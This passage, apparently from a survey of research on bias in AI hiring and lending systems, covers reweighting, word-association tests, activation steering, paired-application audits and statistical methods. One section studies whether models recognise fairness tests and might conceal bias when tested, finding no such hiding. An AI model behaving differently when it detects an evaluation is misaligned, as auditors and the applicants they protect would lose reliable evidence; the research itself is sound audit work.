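| Size of the higher-rate group | Rise in its false-negative rate (points) | Extra people missed per 10,000 members | Share of the narrowing due to this rise |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20% of the population | 6.1 | 82 | 74% |
| 50% | 3.6 to 5.3 | 48 to 53 | 42% |
| 80% | 2.0 | 20 | 15% |

Small groups lose more because of how the weights shift predictions. In a logistic regression that includes group membership as an input, reweighting changes the log-odds of everyone in group g by approximately

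shift = logit P(y) − logit P(y | g), where logit(p) = log(p / (1 − p))

This moves each group towards the overall rate. A large group moves little because it mostly determines that rate, while a small group moves further. In the lending example, the shift for group A is logit(0.45) − logit(0.60) = −0.61. An applicant from group A with a 60% predicted chance of approval would drop to 45%, which would change the decision from approval to denial if the threshold were 50%.

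The researchers found the same overall pattern with five other types of model. For a minority with the higher rate, the false-negative rate rose by 3.9 to 6.2 points. With a decision tree, there was almost no difference between the groups in this condition before reweighting, and a difference of 4.3 points afterward. Overall accuracy changed by less than 0.1 points in every case, so an auditor who looked only at accuracy would have missed the shift. Ionescu and colleagues recommend reporting error rates for each group before and after reweighting.

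The results are less worrying for the usual case in hiring and lending, where the minority has the lower recorded success rate. In that condition, the minority's false-negative rate fell by 11.2 points and the majority's rose by 2.0. The researchers give mortgage approval and résumé selection as examples, and point out that past discrimination may have lowered the minority's rate, in which case reweighting may correct an error in the data. Reweighting is most dangerous for a small group that truly has a higher success rate than everyone else, because the model would start to reject its qualified members.

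The simulated models also had each person's group as an input. A lender's model may have only proxies for race or sex, and the researchers expect reweighting to have less predictable effects in that case.

### Newer methods and larger models

Kamiran and Calders give the same weight to every record with the same group and outcome, while newer methods choose a weight for each record. *IFFair* (Yang, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) uses an influence function, which Brunet and colleagues applied to newspaper articles, to estimate how each record affects the model's errors for each group. It then reduces the weight of records that help the privileged group at the other group's expense, while limiting the loss of accuracy.

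Yang and colleagues tested two versions of the method on 28 combinations of seven datasets and four fairness measures. With logistic regression, one version reduced unfairness by more than half in 17 combinations and the other in 19, which is promising for scorecards that use logistic regression. But the only lending dataset, German credit, compared applicants by age, so the results provide little evidence about gender or race in credit decisions. The datasets are also all tables, so it is unclear whether the method would work as well on résumés.

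The experiments on biographies have a different limitation. They used small, older models. BERT has about 110 million parameters and RoBERTa 125 million, while current generative models have billions. Employers also often prompt a generative model without fine-tuning it, so nothing overwrites what it learned earlier.

In *Bias after Prompting*, Sivakumar, Mackraz and colleagues (2025) at Apple tested four models of 7 to 70 billion parameters for gender bias in two ways. They first had each model continue WinoBias sentences, then asked it multiple-choice questions about the same sentences. In both tests, they measured how much more often the model chose each of 40 occupations when the sentence contained a male pronoun than when it contained a female one. The two sets of results correlated at 0.94 or more for every model. The correlation stayed at 0.90 or above when the prompt included 20 to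 100 worked examples, even if the examples were balanced or went against the stereotype.

A high correlation means the pattern across occupations persisted, but the size of the bias could still change. In Llama 3 70B, the average difference fell from 22.0% when the model continued sentences to 9.9% when it answered questions. The high correlations are also less surprising because the researchers used the same model, sentences and measure both times. Steed and colleagues ran a much harder test by comparing two different measures before and after retraining.

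If an employer has fine-tuned a classifier on its own records, the auditor should therefore look first at the task data and the classifier's errors for each group, because the pretrained model's association score is a poor predictor of the classifier's bias. If the employer only prompts a model, the model's existing associations matter more, and the auditor can measure them with the employer's own prompts. None of these studies fine-tuned a model with billions of parameters on real hiring or loan records, so it is uncertain whether task data would outweigh pretraining as strongly in such a model as in RoBERTa.

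## Associations that persist in a model without changing its decisions

To learn whether the associations in a prompted model affect its decisions, researchers have to measure both in the same model. Several teams have done this since 2024, and their results depend heavily on the kind of decision they asked the model to make.

### Word associations and forced choices

*Explicitly unbiased large language models still form biased associations* (Bai, Wang and colleagues, 2025) tested eight chat models, including GPT-4 and Claude 3 Opus. GPT-4 looked unbiased on the usual benchmarks. For example, when a question gave too little information to choose between two people, it correctly declined to choose 98% of the time. The researchers then gave the models two tasks adapted from psychology.

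In the first task, the model receives a list of words and writes one of two group labels after each. The score is

bias = N(a, A) / [N(a, A) + N(a, B)] + N(b, B) / [N(b, A) + N(b, B)] − 1

Here a and b are the groups, A and B are the words stereotypically linked with each, and N(a, A) is the number of words from A that the model pairs with a. The score runs from −1 to 1, and 0 means no association. In one answer, GPT-4 sorted 14 school subjects between "boy" and "girl". It gave "girl" five humanities subjects and two sciences, and "boy" the reverse, for a score of 5/7 + 5/7 − 1 = 0.43.

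In the second task, the model writes short profiles of two people and then assigns one of two options to each. In one prompt, a married couple, Julia and Ben, will lead one workshop on weddings and one on management. The score is the share of assignments that follow the stereotype, so 0.5 means no bias.

Averaged over 21 stereotypes and all eight models, the association score was 0.243 and the decision score was 0.647. On the association score's scale, the decision score would be 0.647 − 0.353 = 0.29, so the two biases were about equally large. The decision average excludes the roughly 20% of prompts that the models refused to answer.

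The averages for individual stereotypes, from the supplement by Bai and colleagues, match much less well:

| Stereotype | Association (0 = none) | Decisions (0.5 = none) |
|---|---|---|
| Skin tone | 0.781 | 0.539 |
| The words "black" and "white" | 0.705 | 0.635 |
| Typically Black names | −0.027 | 0.722 |
| Typically Asian names | −0.030 | 0.783 |
| Gender and career | 0.357 | 0.744 |
| Gender and science | 0.304 | 0.667 |

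The models did not link Black names with unpleasant words, yet in 72% of their decisions they gave the person with the Black name the less favourable option, such as a secretary's job instead of an executive's. For skin tone, they had the strongest association but almost no decision bias. Across all 21 stereotypes, average association and average decision bias correlate at only about −0.1. One likely reason is that the word task for names used pleasant and unpleasant words, while the decisions concerned job status. A similar mismatch may partly explain why Goldfarb-Tarrant and colleagues found no consistent relationship between WEAT scores and a system's errors.

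Bai and colleagues found a link between GPT-4's word associations and its decisions when they put both tasks into one prompt. A rise of 1 in the association score multiplied the odds of a biased decision by 2.68. If the odds were even at a score of 0, the probability would rise from 50% to 73% at a score of 1. But GPT-4 made the decision with its own word assignments in context, so it may have stayed consistent with them. The researchers had also designed the two tasks to resemble each other, and in their supplement they describe the correlation as serving "primarily as a sanity check".

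GPT-4 was less biased when it assessed one person at a time and answered yes or no than when it made a decision about two people together. This distinction matters to an auditor because a résumé screener often ranks applicants against each other, while a lender can approve or deny each application separately. The two-person task was also unusually likely to produce stereotyped decisions. It required the model to treat the two people differently but gave it no evidence about who was better qualified, so even a slight association could determine its decision.

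### What a word task measures

The Implicit Association Test uses reaction times to detect associations that people may not be aware of or may not want to admit. A model has no reaction time to measure, and its answer may reflect only recognition of a familiar pattern. *Comparing Implicit and Explicit Language Attitudes toward the Dutch multiethnolect Straattaal* (2026) reports a similar task in which people paired words with names. Their average score was 0.84, many followed the stereotype completely, and openly naming the social groups made no difference. The paper concludes that people were answering deliberately, and therefore questions whether the task measures implicit bias in models. A high score is good evidence that a model has learned a stereotype, but weaker evidence that the stereotype will affect the model's decisions.

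The scores also vary between models. In *A Two-Stage Statistical Framework for Evaluating Associative Interference in Large Language Models*, Cohen and Kincaid (2026) had three newer models sort words under pairings that matched a stereotype, such as "male" with "career", or went against it. For gender and career, Claude Sonnet 4's accuracy was 8.6 percentage points lower when the pairing went against the stereotype. The difference was 1.7 points for Gemini 2.5 Pro and 0.4 points for GPT-5, which is indistinguishable from zero. An auditor cannot assume that what Bai and colleagues found in GPT-4 holds for its successors.

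A model's word associations can suggest the opposite of what it decides. In *Large Language Models Discriminate Against Speakers of German Dialects*, Bui, Holtermann and colleagues (2025) gave ten models an association task and a decision task about people who write in dialect or in standard German. Germans tend to see dialect speakers as friendly. The models linked dialect writers with words like "unfriendly", but in decisions such as whether to match a writer with a chatty or a distant co-worker, they followed the human stereotype and treated dialect writers as friendly.

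### Chilean surnames and social status

The decisions in these studies involved little or no evidence about the people concerned. Abdullah X (2026), in *Status Association Does Not Reliably Predict Decision Leakage*, tested what happens when the model is also given relevant qualifications. Surnames in Santiago, Chile, are linked to class, and families with high-status surnames are concentrated in a few wealthy neighbourhoods. The study used ten elite, ten common and ten rare surnames. The rare surnames were a control, because elite surnames are often unusual and a model might react to rarity instead of status.

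To measure association, the study gave each model only a surname and had it distribute 100 points of probability among universities of different prestige, and among types of secondary school. The score was the average number of points given to the high-status outcomes. To measure decisions, the study used 192 invented profiles for university admission, hiring, research fellowships and legal aid. Each profile contained four kinds of legitimate evidence, and the model scored it with an elite surname, with a common surname and with no name. Including the additional tests, each of the eight models received 1,032 prompts, for a total of 8,256 responses.

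The table shows the difference between elite and common surnames. The decision effect is in standard deviations (SD) of the scores.

| Model | Association (points) | Decision effect (SD) | Equivalent within ±0.10 SD |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.6 Flash | +62.10 | 0.000 | yes |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | +53.60 | +0.002 | yes |
| Mistral Medium 3.5 | +41.75 | −0.002 | yes |
| GPT-5.4 Mini | +40.80 | −0.049 | no |
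| Qwen 3.7 Max | +36.85 | +0.031 | yes |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | +10.00 | −0.021 | yes |
| Llama 4 Maverick | +7.00 | +0.095 | no |
| GPT-5.4 Nano | +6.00 | −0.034 | no |

Seven of the eight models gave elite surnames significantly more high-status points than common ones, and all eight gave them more than rare ones. But the two models with the strongest associations made practically the same decisions regardless of surname. Strong associations therefore need not affect a model's decisions, at least when it has clear evidence to go on.

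Whether a model stated an association also made little difference to how it scored profiles. In another version of the association test, the models could answer that a surname was not enough to judge by. Gemini 3.6 Flash inferred status from every elite surname and from none of the others, while DeepSeek V3.2 always declined to judge. Both gave almost identical scores to profiles with elite and common surnames.

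Qwen 3.7 Max scored a profile 2.7 points lower with an elite surname than with no name, 3.3 points lower with a common surname and 5.8 points lower with a rare one. Abdullah X interprets this as a reaction to the presence of any name. A test that compared only elite and common surnames would have missed that reaction.

### Testing for a negligible difference

An ordinary significance test checks whether the data rule out a difference of zero. Failure to rule it out is poor evidence of equal treatment, because a small or noisy study will usually fail even if the true difference is large. An equivalence test reverses the burden of proof. Before seeing the results, the researcher chooses a bound δ below which a difference would be too small to matter, and then has to rule out anything larger. This takes two one-sided tests:

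t₁ = (d + δ) / SE and t₂ = (d − δ) / SE

The estimated difference is d, and SE is its standard error. In a large sample, the result counts as equivalent at the 5% level if t₁ is above 1.65 and t₂ is below −1.65. This is the same as requiring the 90% confidence interval to lie between −δ and +δ.

Suppose the bound is 0.10 and a study estimates a difference of 0.02 with a standard error of 0.03. Then t₁ is 4.0 and t₂ is −2.7, so the study establishes equivalence. With a standard error of 0.06, t₁ is 2.0 and t₂ is −1.3, so the study does not establish equivalence. Roughly the same thing happened with GPT-5.4 Mini, whose 95% interval ran from about −0.15 to +0.04 standard deviations, so the study could not exclude a meaningful penalty for elite names.

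Llama 4 Maverick failed because its estimate was close to the bound. It was the only model with a statistically significant preference for elite names (p = 0.040), but with eight models, the chance that at least one will reach significance by luck is about one in three.

The bound is a matter of judgment, and a difference of 0.10 standard deviations can matter in hiring. If scores follow a normal distribution and an employer's cutoff admits 10% of one group, the same cutoff would admit 11.9% of a group whose scores are shifted up by 0.10, a selection-rate ratio of 0.84. With a cutoff that admits 1%, the ratio would be 0.77, below the four-fifths threshold. The estimates for the five models that passed were much smaller than the bound, at most 0.031, but an auditor should still derive the bound from the employer's actual cutoff.

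### The correlation across eight models

Abdullah X also tested whether models with stronger associations had larger decision effects. The correlation was 0.20, which is not significantly different from zero. But eight models are far too few to estimate a correlation well. A standard way to calculate the uncertainty is to transform the correlation r:

z = ½ ln[(1 + r) / (1 − r)], with standard error 1 / √(n − 3)

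With r = 0.20 and n = 8, z is 0.20 with a standard error of 0.45, which gives a 95% interval for the correlation of about −0.59 to 0.79. The data are compatible with a strong relationship in either direction, so the paper claims only that it found no reliable link.

The coefficient is also fragile because it is based on raw score differences, which give the most influence to models with widely spread scores. With the standardized effects in the table, the correlation would be about −0.19. A comparison of 80 pairs of surnames within models gave 0.065, but pairs from the same model are not independent, so this figure is less precise than it looks. Most of the decision effects were also close to zero, and the larger ones were imprecise, which left little to correlate. The individual results for Gemini and Claude are better evidence than the correlation.

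These results may not extend to less structured decisions. The profiles presented the evidence neatly, which leaves little room for a stereotype to affect the decision. Removing the explicit weights for each kind of evidence did not produce a significant gap, but real résumés are much messier than these profiles. Abdullah X had planned to repeat the runs and vary the language and provider, but cancelled these checks because spending had passed a preset limit of $6.75. The study concerns class, so it is only indirect evidence about race and gender.

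### Internal differences in a mortgage model

Tripathy and Buckmann examined the internals of the post-trained Gemma 3, whose mortgage decisions showed no gap between typically Black and typically white names. The model was also about equally confident in both cases, so it was not applying a penalty too small to change its decisions.

A language model processes its input in a series of layers, 48 in this version of Gemma 3. The model's intermediate result after each layer is a long list of numbers called the hidden state. For each pair of applications, the researchers subtracted the hidden state for the white name from the one for the Black name, and they averaged the results at each layer into a difference vector, μ. The length of this vector grew from almost 0 in the first layer to about 1,200 in the second-to-last, and fell to about 8 in the last. Even at its longest, it was only about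 1% of the size of the hidden state.

To test whether the difference could affect decisions, the researchers added a multiple of it to the hidden state h while the model was processing an application:

new h = h + αμ

This technique is called activation steering. A positive α moves an application with a white name towards the typical state for Black names, and a negative α does the opposite. The researchers used 100 pairs of applications. Before steering, the model approved 32 with the white name and 31 with the Black name. Adding 40 times the vector at layers 18 to 24 turned almost all of the 32 approvals into denials. Moving approved applications with Black names in the other direction had little effect, and neither direction turned many denials into approvals. Steering in the late layers also did little. But when the researchers took the vector from a late layer and added 10 times that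 vector at layer 24, all 32 approvals became denials.

When the main tests were repeated on two other models, both also made equal decisions despite growing internal differences. In Qwen2.5, steering worked best in the opposite direction, turning approvals for Black names into denials. In Llama 3.1, strong steering made the output incoherent, so the test was inconclusive.

### Dormant risk or artefact

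Tripathy and Buckmann interpret the steering results as evidence of a hidden bias that post-training suppresses but does not remove. The strength of the steering is a reason to doubt this. Steering with α = 1 roughly imitates a change of name, and changing the actual name made almost no difference. With α = 40, the added vector is about 40% of the size of the hidden state, if the 1% figure holds for those layers. No applicant's name would change the hidden state that much. The multiplier for late-layer vectors is smaller, but this does not resolve the problem because those vectors are much longer to begin with.

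Two findings suggest that the effect is more than general damage to the model. First, steering equally hard in the opposite direction did not cause the same denials. Second, vectors based on two sets of names from the same racial group had much less effect. But those vectors were also shorter, so multiplying them by the same number disturbed the model less. Using vectors of equal length would make the comparison fairer.

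The reversal in Qwen2.5 is harder to explain as a stereotype learned from text. If both models had learned to associate Black borrowers with higher risk, moving towards Black names should lead to denials in both. The difference between names may instead happen to overlap with the direction that separates approval from denial, in a way that varies between models. The experiments do not show which explanation is right.

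These findings show that information about race, or something closely related to it, reaches the layers where the model forms its decision. For a lender that uses the model unchanged, with the prompt the researchers tested, this is weak evidence of a risk to applicants. It matters more if the lender rewrites the prompt, fine-tunes the model or installs a new version, because the model may not continue to ignore the information.

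### Sentence preferences and decisions

*Tracing LLM Bias across Training* found that post-training hardly changed models' preferences for stereotyped sentences. This does not necessarily contradict the results above, because benchmarks like CrowS-Pairs compare how probable a model finds two sentences, not what it decides. A model could assign a stereotyped sentence ten times the probability of its counterpart and still produce neither in a million answers.

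When a model decides on an application, it compares two possible answers after reading the evidence. Suppose a positive score means approval, the evidence contributes +3.0, and an association with the applicant's name contributes −0.2. The application is still approved, but the same association would lead to rejection if the evidence contributed only +0.1. Post-training can also reduce the name's contribution to almost nothing without changing the model's sentence preferences, which would fit the equal confidence that Tripathy and Buckmann observed. A model can therefore show stereotypes on a benchmark and still treat applicants equally. The reverse is also possible. Hiring gaps have even changed direction between generations of models.

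### Whether output tests are enough

Tripathy and Buckmann argue that auditors should not rely only on a model's decisions, and propose that regulators could require vendors to carry out steering tests as well. The best argument for this is that an internal test might reveal a weakness that did not appear in the prompts and applications the auditor tried. But nobody has yet shown that sensitivity to steering predicts unequal treatment in ordinary use, and Tripathy and Buckmann leave it to future research to examine how hidden bias is connected to a model's vulnerability. Most buyers of commercial models also cannot see the hidden states needed for a steering test.

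It is also unclear what a good internal result would look like. Sun, Mao and colleagues (2025) found in *Aligned but Blind* that post-training increased bias in word association tasks. In ambiguous contexts, the post-trained models represented race less in their early layers than models without that training, and this probably kept their safeguards from activating. If so, a model that represents race internally may sometimes treat people more fairly than one that does not. Bai and colleagues similarly warn that a model with no associations might be unable to recognise a stereotype.

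Auditors can't rely on a model's written reasoning instead of testing its decisions, because a model can give a biased answer after reasoning that looks neutral. *Do Biased Models Have Biased Thoughts?* (Rajwal, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared the reasoning steps of five models with their answers to questions about social groups. In most cases, the correlation between bias in the reasoning and bias in the answers was below 0.6.

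A hiring or lending system's decisions are the most direct evidence for an auditor judging that system. An association score or a steering test can at most suggest where to look. The output test has to resemble the system's actual use, because a model that assesses applicants fairly one at a time may not rank them fairly. A test with few borderline applications can also miss a small penalty, but comparing the scores behind the decisions can reveal it even if no decision changes.

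## Paired-application tests of hiring models

Economists developed paired-application tests to study human employers, and researchers now submit the same kind of applications to language models. The results for human employers are a useful benchmark because screening models replace or assist recruiters who were not neutral either.

### The gap among human employers

For *Systemic Discrimination Among Large U.S. Employers*, Kline, Rose and Walters (2022) sent 83,643 fictitious applications for entry-level jobs at 108 large American companies. Most jobs received four pairs of applications, each with one distinctively Black and one distinctively white name. Software randomly assigned the schools, past jobs and other details, so the applications in a pair differed in more than the name, but these differences average out over thousands of pairs.

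Within 30 days, employers contacted 25.1% of the applicants with white names and 23.0% of those with Black names. The gap of about 2.1 percentage points is far too large for chance to explain in a sample of this size. Yet the selection-rate ratio is 0.92, well above the four-fifths rule's threshold of 0.8.

Companies varied widely around this average. The 20% of companies that discriminated most accounted for nearly half of the contacts that Black applicants lost. Men and women received the same number of contacts on average, but only because companies that favoured men offset those that favoured women. A model with a gap of 2.1 points would therefore discriminate more than the recruiters at many companies and less than those at some others.

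Kline and colleagues also checked whether employers reacted to the social class a name implies. Among first names associated with the same race and sex, they detected no difference in contact rates. This suggests the employers responded mainly to race, although it does not show that language models do the same.

### What "85.1% of tests" means

The résumé-ranking simulation described at the start comes from *Gender, Race, and Intersectional Bias in Resume Screening via Language Model Retrieval* (Wilson and Caliskan, 2024). Its best-known result is that three embedding models favoured white names over Black ones in 85.1% of cases. Each case is a significance test, so the figure is not a difference in hiring rates.

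The researchers ran one test for each combination of three models and nine occupations, 27 in all. In each test, they counted the white and Black names among the selected résumés and used a chi-square test to compare the counts with an even split:

χ² = sum of (observed − expected)² / expected = n(2p − 1)²

Here n is the number of selected résumés and p is the share with white names. A result above 3.84 is significant at the 5% level. White names were significantly favoured in about 23 of the 27 tests.

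The percentage does not measure the size of the differences, and with so many résumés a very small difference can be statistically significant. The study had 133 résumés for accountants, each shown with 80 names, and 99 job descriptions. Keeping the top 10% for each description produces about 105,000 selections. If 50.4% of them had white names, χ² would be 105,000 × 0.008², or 6.7, and the test would count as a preference for white names, even though the selection-rate ratio would be 0.98. The formula also treats the selections as independent, although the same résumé appears many times, so it overstates the certainty of the result.

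Which group the models favoured depended on the names the researchers used. In the main experiment, Wilson and Caliskan deliberately used white names that were more common than the Black names. When they replaced these with white names about as common as the Black ones, the models favoured Black names in 51.9% of the tests and white names in 22.2%. The apparent preference for white names was thus at least partly a preference for common names.

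Real applicants with rare names would be at a disadvantage either way. An auditor who wants to know whether Black applicants lose out should use names in the proportions found in the applicant pool. Matching names for frequency helps to explain why they lose out, but the matching in this study was rough. Mistral, which made the underlying model, does not publish its training corpus, so the researchers used Dolma as a substitute. They counted first names as single words, so the counts for "May", "Hope" and "Grant" probably include ordinary uses of those words. The shared surname Williams also made some full names far more common than others. "John Williams" appears 643,330 times in Dolma, while "Mohammad Williams" appears three times.

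The disadvantage of Black men compared with Black women is harder to attribute to name frequency. The models favoured Black women's names in 66.7% of the tests and Black men's in 14.8%, even though the women's names were mostly rarer.

The results also show that an association score can be a poor predictor of a ranking. Word vectors link engineering with men, but one model, GritLM, significantly preferred women's names for engineering jobs, where women hold 15.4% of positions. GritLM was the only model with significant preferences for women's names. Wilson and Caliskan conclude that the models mostly favour certain groups in general rather than reproduce the make-up of each occupation.

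### Fourteen models that answer yes or no

Gao, Jiang and Yan (2026), in *Can LLMs Hire Fairly?*, measured decisions more directly. They had 14 generative models act as a hiring manager and answer "yes" or "no" to whether an applicant should get a callback (a telephone interview). Each model received four pairs of applications for each of 6,006 real entry-level job postings, or 24,024 pairs. Within each pair, only the name differed.

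The table shows the results for half of the models. The callback rates are from the race test, and a minus sign means the model favoured Black or female names.

| Model | Released | Callback rate | White minus Black (points) | Male minus female (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5-turbo | May 2023 | 91% | +2.12 | +1.92 |
| Claude 3 Haiku | March 2024 | 25% | −0.35 (not significant) | −5.80 |
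| GPT-4o-mini | July 2024 | 48% | −0.61 | −1.85 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | July 2024 | 42% | −3.01 | −0.84 |
| DeepSeek-V3.1 | August 2025 | 44% | −1.04 | −2.12 |
| GPT-5.4-mini | March 2026 | 78% | −0.14 (not significant) | +0.11 (not significant) |
| GLM-5.1 | April 2026 | 65% | −1.60 | −0.67 |

GPT-3.5-turbo was the only model that favoured white names. Of the 13 later models, nine significantly favoured Black names and four showed no significant gap. Two of the nine results would no longer be significant after a correction for testing 14 models.

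Gao and colleagues write that GPT-3.5-turbo's racial gap was larger than the human employers' gap, which they give as 1.6 percentage points. But Kline and colleagues report a human gap of 2.1 points, practically the same as the model's 2.12. Even equal gaps are hard to compare here, because the model accepted 91% of applicants and the employers accepted 24%. A Black name lowered the odds of success by about 11% with the human employers and by about 23% with GPT-3.5-turbo.

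Of the gaps in the table, only Claude 3 Haiku's gender gap is large enough to fail the four-fifths rule. With an overall callback rate of 25%, a gap of 5.80 points implies rates of about 22.1% for men and 27.9% for women, a ratio of 0.79.

### McNemar's test

In a paired test, most pairs reveal nothing about discrimination because both applicants get the same answer. McNemar's test uses only the discordant pairs, in which one applicant gets a callback and the other does not. If b pairs favour the white name and c pairs favour the Black name, the statistic is

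χ² = (|b − c| − 1)² / (b + c)

Subtracting 1 corrects for using a smooth curve to approximate whole-number counts. If race made no difference, each discordant pair would be equally likely to favour either name, and the statistic would exceed 3.84 about 5% of the time.

GPT-3.5-turbo had 1,396 discordant pairs, of which 953 favoured the white name and 443 the Black name:

χ² = (|953 − 443| − 1)² / (953 + 443) = 509² / 1,396 ≈ 185.6

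Its square root, 13.6, is roughly the number of standard errors between the result and an even split. Comparing the two callback rates without accounting for the pairing would give only about 8 standard errors. The gap between the rates, calculated from the same counts, is (953 − 443) / 24,024 = 2.12%.

A model can have many discordant pairs without a racial gap. GPT-oss-120b had 2,803, twice as many as GPT-3.5-turbo, but 1,382 favoured the white name and 1,421 the Black name (χ² = 0.5). Changing the name changed this model's decision in nearly 12% of pairs, and an applicant might reasonably object to that even though neither race was consistently favoured. To measure how much a model reacts to names in general, an auditor can add pairs in which both names suggest the same race and sex.

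The four pairs for each posting are not fully independent, because a model may treat similar applications for the same job alike. Gao and colleagues therefore repeated the analysis with the posting as the unit, and their main conclusions did not change. However, GPT-oss-120b gave callbacks to 13% of applicants in the race test and 45% in the gender test, although both tests used the same prompt and job postings. The paper does not explain this difference, so at least this model's results need checking.

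### Whether newer models reversed the bias

Gao and colleagues describe their results as a reversal between generations of models and suggest that post-training caused it. In their view, developers first trained models away from the pro-white patterns in their corpora, overshot, and later moved closer to neutrality. This is plausible, since post-training also increased the share of women in OLMo's texts. But the researchers did not test this explanation. Doing so would require giving the same applications to a model before and after post-training.

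The evidence for a reversal is also weak, because only one of the 14 models, GPT-3.5-turbo, dates from 2023. It differs from the others in ways besides age, such as accepting nearly every applicant.

Other studies found bias in the opposite direction in the same model. *Auditing the Use of Language Models to Guide Hiring Decisions*, by Gaebler, Goel and colleagues, tested GPT-3.5 and seven other models, several of them also from 2023. On average, the models rated women moderately higher than men, and mostly rated Black, Hispanic and Asian applicants moderately higher than white ones. GPT-3.5's gaps were about average for the eight models. The two teams may have used different versions of GPT-3.5, but the contrast suggests that the direction of its bias depends at least partly on the test.

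Gaebler and colleagues obtained the files of 801 real applicants for teaching jobs in a Texas school district, including résumés and transcripts of video interviews. They made eight versions of each file, one for each combination of four races and two sexes, and changed names, pronouns and other signals to match. The models summarised each applicant's qualifications before giving a hiring score from 1 to 5. For GPT-3.5, the general pattern persisted when the researchers reworded the prompt, left out the interviews, replaced the district with a mostly white one or told the model to follow federal guidelines on discrimination.

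The published version, *Auditing large language models for race & gender disparities* (2025), also suggests post-training as the cause but describes this as a hypothesis. Two teams have proposed this explanation, but that does not make it better tested.

### Why race and gender need to be tested together

A name signals both race and sex, and a model can react to the combination. *Measuring Gender and Racial Biases in Large Language Models* (An, Huang and colleagues, 2024) examined this. The researchers had five models score about 361,000 invented résumés with randomly assigned qualifications from 0 to 100, according to their own summary, *AI hiring tools exhibit complex gender and racial biases* (VoxDev, 2025). The table compares GPT-3.5 Turbo's results for other groups with its results for white men. The last column assumes that an employer advances everyone who scores at least 80, about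 35% of applicants.

| Group | Difference in score | Change in chance of advancing (points) |
|---|---|---|
| Black women | +0.379 | +1.7 |
| White women | +0.223 | +1.4 |
| Black men | −0.303 | −1.4 |

A Black name raised women's scores by 0.156 points on a 100-point scale and lowered men's by 0.303. In a test of race alone, with equal numbers of men and women, the average effect would be only −0.07 points. An auditor might then conclude that the model was nearly neutral, although Black men were clearly at a disadvantage.

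All five models favoured women, and most penalised Black men. Among human employers, by contrast, Kline and colleagues found that the penalty for a Black name was 1.4 points larger for women than for men. If the models learned their preferences from text that reflects such discrimination, something in their training changed the pattern considerably. In their summary, An and colleagues mention both the training data and overcorrection by developers as possible causes, but the experiment cannot distinguish between them.

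### A test of the tests

These studies differ in their models, résumés, names and questions, so comparing them does not show which difference matters. In *The Audit Decides the Verdict*, Vohra and Ravikiran (2026) held the applications constant and varied the format. They made 40,726 requests to five recent models, including Claude Sonnet 5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro. Most of the requests concerned hiring, consumer credit or medical triage. Each field had 12 basic profiles, which appeared under 40 names. The models rated applications from 1 to 5, accepted or rejected them one at a time, or ranked four at once.

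For each combination of three fields and three formats, the researchers planned to compare Black, Hispanic and Asian applicants with white applicants, and women with men, making 36 comparisons in total. About two would be expected to reach the 5% significance level by chance even if the models were neutral. After a standard correction for multiple comparisons, none was significant.

In accept-or-reject hiring decisions, the gap between Black and white names was −0.2 percentage points, with an interval from −0.5 to +0.2. The study would very probably have detected a gap as large as GPT-3.5-turbo's 2.12 points or Llama-3.1-8B's 3.01 points. The result for ratings is less clear, because Black names received 0.047 points more than white names in hiring and 0.045 more in lending, and both intervals exclude zero before the correction. Vohra and Ravikiran acknowledge that this could be a small but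 consistent advantage for Black names.

To check that their method could detect bias, they added artificial gaps to the triage rankings. The method estimated a gap of 0.50 standard deviations as 0.48 and a gap of 0.10 as 0.08, but the interval for the smaller gap included zero. It could therefore have missed a small gap in the rankings, although extra hiring data later ruled out a penalty for Black names of more than about 0.05 places in a ranking of four.

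As in the Chilean surname study, the profiles were short and orderly, so the results do not show what the models would do with messy résumés.

### The order of the candidates

In the ranking test, the first candidate on the list gained 0.11 places, or 0.094 standard deviations. This was about twice the largest demographic effect, 0.049 standard deviations, but the difference was not statistically significant. The data therefore show only that position mattered at least about as much as race or sex.

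Position can matter far more when a model has to choose between two candidates. *Fragile preferences* reports that when GPT-4o-mini compared a man and a woman, it chose the candidate in its preferred position 92.8% of the time and the woman 54.8% of the time.

A simple calculation shows how order could produce a false gender gap. Suppose a model has no gender preference but picks the candidate in its preferred position 92.8% of the time. If women occupy that position in 55% of the comparisons, the model picks a woman in

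0.55 × 0.928 + 0.45 × 0.072 = 54.3%

of them. A slightly uneven order would thus create about as large a gap as the one measured in GPT-4o-mini. Auditors can avoid this by showing every pair in both orders. In an employer's own system, the order of the candidates might follow the alphabet or the time of application, and the auditor should test whether that order favours some groups.

Vohra and Ravikiran also found a false racial gap in their own experiment. In a side test of prompt wordings, Black names appeared to lose 0.32 rating points, but they had accidentally been assigned to weaker applications more often. When the researchers compared the same applications, the difference shrank to 0.01. A paired-application test can therefore show a false gap if the two groups don't have the same qualifications.

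### Models that recognise a test

A model that receives four applications differing only in the name can easily infer what the researcher is testing. Vohra and Ravikiran showed models the earlier requests and asked about their purpose, once with a list of possible answers and once without. The table gives the share of answers describing the request as a test of fairness or bias.

| Request | With a list of answers | In the model's own words |
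|---|---|---|
| Same application, names from four racial groups | 100% | 89% |
| Same application, different hobbies or neighbourhoods | 100% | 89% |
| Different applications, names from four racial groups | 70% | 2% |
| Different applications, names from one group | 74% | 5% |
| One application | 10–96%, depending on the model | 0% |

The list of answers clearly led the models to suspect a fairness test, since they chose that option in 74% of cases with no demographic contrast. Their own descriptions are a better guide to whether they recognised a test, though these may miss some cases. Judging by the descriptions, models nearly always recognise the obvious test but rarely notice one in which the applications differ in quality.

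The models ranked all four applications as equal every time, both when the applications were identical and when only a hobby or neighbourhood differed. These ties may simply result from the matching text and an instruction that allowed equal ranks. They are almost no evidence of how fairly the models would rank real applicants, who are never identical.

A model that recognizes a test is not necessarily hiding a bias. If models were hiding one, a gap should have appeared in the disguised rankings, where they rarely noticed the test. No such gap appeared in hiring, but the disguised rankings in lending and triage were too imprecise to rule out a small penalty.

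### Reinterpreting the earlier results

Candidate order cannot explain the gaps found by Gao and colleagues, Gaebler and colleagues, and An and colleagues, because their models assessed one applicant at a time. Recognition of the test is also an unlikely explanation, though a possible one. No model's output identified a single application as a test of bias without prompting, but some models often selected that answer from a list. The embedding models in Wilson and Caliskan's study compute a similarity for each résumé separately, so order does not affect the scores.

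The new results cast more doubt on tests that compare two people side by side, such as Bai and colleagues' forced-choice tests of chat models. In such a test, the order of the names could determine the outcome as easily as a weak association could. The result may still matter to an employer whose system forces a choice between nearly equal applicants, but it is a poor estimate of bias when qualifications differ.

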